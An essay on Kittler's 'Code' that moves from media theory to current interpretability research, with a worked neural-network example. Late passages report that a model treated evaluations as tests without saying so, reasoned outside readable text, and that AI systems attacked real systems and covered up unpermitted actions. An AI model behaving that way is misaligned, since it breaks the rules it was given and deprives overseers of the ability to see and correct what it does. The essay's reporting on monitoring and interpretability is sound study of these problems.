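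Kittler's formal account of code also leaves out command. The grammar of C determines that x = x + 1 is a well-formed line, but not that a computer should add anything. Kittler has to add that part separately, by saying that modern technology turns code into reality. His formal account explains how a few rules can yield endlessly many programs, while his historical account is about people who make things happen at a distance. The two are connected only by a machine that carries out what the grammar allows, so Kittler returns to hardware.

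The history of a word can show what people used to associate with it, but not what the thing it now names does. *Codex*, for example, once meant a block of wood, which has no bearing on how programs work. Better evidence for connecting code with command comes from the British engineers who built some of the first stored-program machines. They called the instructions "orders" and the full set of them the "order code". Kittler himself offers the Roman connection partly as a suspicion. Perhaps, he writes, code is only the law of the empire that keeps us subject. It is worth asking who writes the rules and who has to live under them, but the Latin does not answer that question.

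### Who carries out the command?

A Roman governor could misread an order, delay it or ignore it. The media theorist Wendy Chun (2008) argues in *On “Sourcery,” or Code as Fetish* that software appeals to people because it seems to remove this possibility. She calls executable code "every lawyer's dream of what law should be" and connects the dream with the army, where giving a command and completing it are supposed to be the same thing. She objects that programmers and theorists treat source code, the text that a programmer writes, as if it were the same as its execution.

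A compiler has to translate source code before it can run. Chun illustrates this with a program that adds one and two. In PowerPC assembler, the program loads the numbers into two registers, puts their sum in a third, copies the result to an address in memory and returns. In the hardware, signals take time to cross the chip, and a logic gate briefly gives a wrong value whenever its inputs change, so engineers must time everything carefully. Chun concludes that source code becomes a source only "after the fact", once all this has worked. People who think the text alone has the power to act are treating it as a fetish, an object whose supposed magic comes from the people and machines around it.

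This is a reason not to simply equate code with command, but it is a weak objection to Kittler. In "There Is No Software", which Chun cites in a footnote, he had followed a typed command past every layer she mentions, down to differences in voltage. In "Code", he made a messaging system one of the conditions for having codes at all. A defender of source code could also reply that engineers have made the steps between text and execution so dependable that the same program does the same thing on millions of machines, and that a programmer who relies on this is not believing in magic. Chun grants that source code does things. In a discussion in the Electronic Book Review, a questioner pressed her on whether everyone who works with code treats it as a fetish, or only those who ignore its context, and whether DNA is a fetish too.

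The question about DNA complicates Kittler's warning, because he writes as if biology had borrowed a respectable idea from mathematics and weakened it. According to Shapiro, in *Wendy Chun on Software Code*, Chun traces the idea of code as a word that acts to genetics rather than to computer engineers. This is chronologically possible, since in 1944, before any stored-program computer ran, the physicist Erwin Schrödinger described chromosomes as "law-code and executive power" in one, which is very close to what Kittler finds in *imperium*.

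Florian Cramer, who helped translate Kittler's essay into English, goes back further still in *Words Made Flesh*, finding executable code in magic, Kabbalah, musical composition and experimental poetry centuries before the computer. In notes that dusan (2010) posted as *Cramer : software/code*, a piano score counts as software if both a pianist and a player piano, which works from holes in a roll of paper, can execute it. If Cramer is right, execution does not require any particular kind of hardware, or even a machine.

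Kittler could say that the pianist understands the score, chooses a tempo and may refuse to play, and that the player piano does none of this. Cramer himself makes part of this argument in his entry on language for the *Software Studies* lexicon. According to student notes in pzwiki's *Sfwarstudieslexicon*, he describes executing a computer language as manipulating a machine, not as a social performance resting on human conventions. Even so, Kittler cannot dismiss human execution. When Turing wrote his paper in 1936, a "computer" was usually a person who calculated by fixed rules, and he modelled his machine on one. The orders sent along the Roman roads could also be carried out only by people.

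## Can people still read the code that machines learn?

At the end of *Code oder wie sich etwas anders schreiben lässt*, Kittler discusses programs that nobody has written. If programmers gave a robot some initial code and it then learned from its surroundings, he says, they would not know what it had learned. His example from existing technology is the hidden layers of neural networks, which lie between input and output and get their settings from training. He calls the example good but "still trivial", and says that designers can lose track of the computation in these layers even when the result is fine.

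Kittler concludes that people face a dilemma, and he suspects it has no solution. They can write code themselves, and at its best such code reveals something about its subject, as a constant of nature does. But this takes millions of lines of code and billions of dollars in digital hardware. Or they can leave the job to machines that draw code from their environment, but then they cannot read the code or, as Kittler adds, "say" it. He had opened the talk by insisting that we must say the codes that determine us, if only to avoid disappearing beneath them.

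Kittler was wrong about the costs. Learned systems now need the most expensive hardware and enormous amounts of data. Heilmann and Schröter, in *Friedrich A. Kittler* (2024), explain the boom in machine learning with Kittler's idea that media escalate by responding to other media. They argue that networked computers produced more data than people could deal with, which made machine learning both possible and necessary.

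### Seven numbers

In C, a programmer can write the rule of the half-adder's "exclusive or" gate as a != b, meaning "a is not equal to b". A neural network can do the same job with two units in a hidden layer:

h₁ = max(0, 1.7a − 1.9b)

h₂ = max(0, −1.4a + 1.2b)

score = 0.8h₁ + 1.1h₂ − 0.4

The expression max(0, …) turns any negative number into zero. The network outputs 1 if the score is positive and 0 otherwise.

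| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.7 | 0 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |

These seven numbers are invented, but training produces numbers like them. A training program starts with random values and compares the network's answers with the correct ones. It then moves each value slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Nobody writes in the rule that the inputs have to differ, and none of the seven numbers means "differ". What one number does depends on the others. Changing −1.9 to −1.8 doesn't affect the answers, but changing it to −1.0 makes the network wrong about 1 and 1, because b no longer cancels the 1.7 that a contributes.

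Another training run might find a different method. If the hidden units are max(0, 1.1a + 0.9b) and max(0, 1.5a + 1.6b − 1.7), and the score is h₁ − 1.5h₂ − 0.5, all four answers stay the same. The first unit now roughly counts the inputs that are on, and the second lowers the score enough to reverse the answer when both are on. In the original network, each unit detected one of the two ways the inputs can differ.

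Learned weights don't read like a written rule, but a patient person can still work out by hand what these two networks do. Kittler's example is no longer trivial for a large language model, which has billions of weights or more and more possible inputs than anyone could list.

### Speech without a body

Kittler takes his robot from Alan Turing. In a 1948 report, Turing wrote that learning languages would be the most impressive use of a thinking machine because it was the most human, but that it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and moving around. Kittler reads this as a prediction that only robots with sensors and effectors (parts that act on the world) would learn to speak. Turing was more tentative, and was mainly giving a reason to start with something easier, such as cryptography. In 1950 Turing also wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant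 of what was going on inside it. Kittler probably knew this remark, which anticipates his own point about hidden layers, since he had co-edited a German volume of Turing's writings.

Language models have overtaken the prediction about robots, since they can hold a conversation without ever having had a body. They learn mainly from vast amounts of writing, by predicting the next piece of a text. People disagree about how much linguistic competence this gives them. According to *Language Models Model Language* (2025), most users take a model's complex answers as a sign of competence, while orthodox linguists call the competence an illusion, based on criteria from contestable theories of language. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) presents evidence, from tasks resembling invented languages, that models form abstractions by way of meaning.

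A defender of Kittler could say that bodies are still involved indirectly, since people with eyes and legs wrote the texts. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026), which draws on the Italian philosopher Carlo Sini, places the language model "downstream from an immense archive of human inscriptions". I suspect Kittler would have liked this description, because it makes the model a late product of the history of writing. But it doesn't support his prediction, which was about what the machine itself would need. He was right that the machine's knowledge would be obscure to its makers, but the machine did not need sensors and effectors to acquire that knowledge.

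### From words to programs

Kittler ends the talk by saying that anyone who has written code knows that the words from which a program develops lead only to bugs, and that the program suddenly runs once the programmer's head is completely empty of words. So programmers, he says, can hardly pass on their code by talking about it. He hopes the same has not just happened with his lecture.

This description of programming is exaggerated, and Kittler's own comments in his assembler files show that he sometimes found words useful. It is also out of date, since someone can now ask a language model in ordinary English for a program that renames every photograph by the time it was taken, and get one that works. But Kittler's suspicion of words still has some basis. The request doesn't specify what should happen to two photographs taken in the same second, and the user may learn what the program does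 with them only when one has overwritten the other.

This also weakens the dilemma, because the alternatives are no longer exclusive. Machines can learn from their surroundings and then produce explicit code. A network that people cannot read can write a program that they can read, test and run without the network. People still don't know how the network arrived at the program, and they may accept far more code than they look at.

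### Looking inside

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a network produces its answers. They study its weights, which are set during training, and its activations, the numbers its hidden layers produce for a particular input. In the table above, the values of h₁ and h₂ are activations.

Neural networks have been hard to read partly because a single unit, or neuron, often seems to respond to several unrelated things. In a well-known image network, one neuron responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. If so, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can read the network, usually by training a second model.

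In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread this evidence. In InceptionV1, an image network that the field studied early on, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata says that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. A companion study of language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. One neuron, for example, responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes.

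Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and The Information calls the research controversial in its headline, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Even if the hypothesis is correct, a description of every neuron would not by itself explain what the neurons do together. Similarly, Kittler's students could learn in an afternoon what INC AX does and still not understand a long program in assembler.

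Two large laboratories have scaled back their ambition to explain networks completely. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could tackle directly. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of networks, but this has proved difficult, and it now prefers work that is likely to help with safety within 18 months.

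Anthropic's researchers have had more success at putting activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model being studied. The first copy describes a list of activations in ordinary language, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations. When the researchers used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model treated its situation as a test without saying so.

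This comes close to what Kittler thought impossible, since people can now read, in sentences, some of what a hidden layer contains. But the translator is itself a pair of large neural networks with their own hidden layers. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even understandable, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now bases some of its monitoring on such tools but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

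Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a simpler tool that applies one fixed linear calculation at each layer to show which concepts the model is using partway through a problem. They ask readers to treat the result like preliminary work that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

Meanwhile, models are getting harder to follow from the outside. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it. But Lindsey says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When a model reasons in its hidden layers, people have less to read, so Kittler's concern is more pressing now than in 2003.

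### Is there anything to read?

The media theorist David Berry thinks the problem is deeper than researchers suppose. In *Vector Theory*, Berry (2026) says that Kittler was right that there is no software, though perhaps not in the way Kittler intended. Kittler assumed that beneath every layer of a program there was something discrete that a person could in principle trace. A language model represents a word as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which give its position in a space, and the word's meaning lies in its position relative to other words. In one famous result, researchers took the numbers for "king", subtracted those for "man", added those for "woman" and landed near "queen". Berry concludes that people can calculate with the model's weights but cannot read them, "because there is nothing to read".

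Berry is right that nobody can look up a weight as one looks up a word, but that does not mean computation has escaped "the symbolic paradigm altogether". Computers store weights as ones and zeros and multiply them with logic gates, so we can still follow the computation down to the voltages, as Kittler does. Conversely, *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis* (2024) shows how a sufficiently large language model can simulate a Turing machine with limited tape. Following the voltages would be a hopeless way to learn why a model gave a particular answer, but this was already true of ordinary programs.

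Berry also says that the opacity is inherent in these systems and that better methods will not remove it. The evidence so far doesn't support a claim that strong. If there were nothing to read, it would be hard to explain why descriptions of neurons help predict when those neurons will respond. Berry makes a better, more modest criticism when he says that interpretability tends to recover isolated circuits and nothing like a model's knowledge as a whole. This fits Lindsey's view that a complete explanation is difficult. Nobody knows yet whether many partial explanations will add up to a general one.

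### A warning without a Terminator

In the passage on hidden layers, the network gives the right answer, and Kittler worries that its designers cannot say how. A bank might have the same problem with a network that correctly predicts who will repay a loan, if the staff cannot give a rejected customer a reason. Some of Kittler's other remarks sound more like the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer network turns on humanity. In "Code" he says that the successors of Turing's machine have come to power, and in 1986 he wrote that war was the beginning and end of all artificial intelligence. Heilmann and Schröter reject this last conclusion, though they accept his idea of escalation.

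Researchers now have another reason to read models. Lindsey mentions AI systems that attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Reading a model could help people investigate such behaviour or catch it in time. Kittler's essay does not explain why a machine would behave like this, so it should not get credit for predicting it.

Kittler returned to learning machines in a February 2007 lecture at transmediale, a Berlin media art festival. The lecture appeared in English as *The Finiteness of Algorithms* (2017). He defines an algorithm by three conditions: the same starting conditions always give the same output, each step determines the next, and the process ends after finitely many steps. A language model can meet all three if its starting conditions include the random numbers it uses to choose among likely words and its answers have a maximum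 length. A process can therefore follow exact rules at every step and still be unreadable to the people who run it.

The lecture makes Kittler's view of learned code look less gloomy. He recalls an exhibition in Chicago about ten years earlier, where a computer-controlled steel hand played an electric guitar. A microphone picked up the sound, and the playing was adjusted by a Kohonen network, a type of neural network that organises itself around its inputs. At seven every morning the guitar began with random notes. By noon it played the blues half right, and by evening, according to its builder, it would be perfect. The machine had a sensor and an effector, like the robot in "Code", and Kittler called it "real computer art". He asked the builder how he had programmed it, rather than what the network had learned, and was delighted to hear that it was in plain C.
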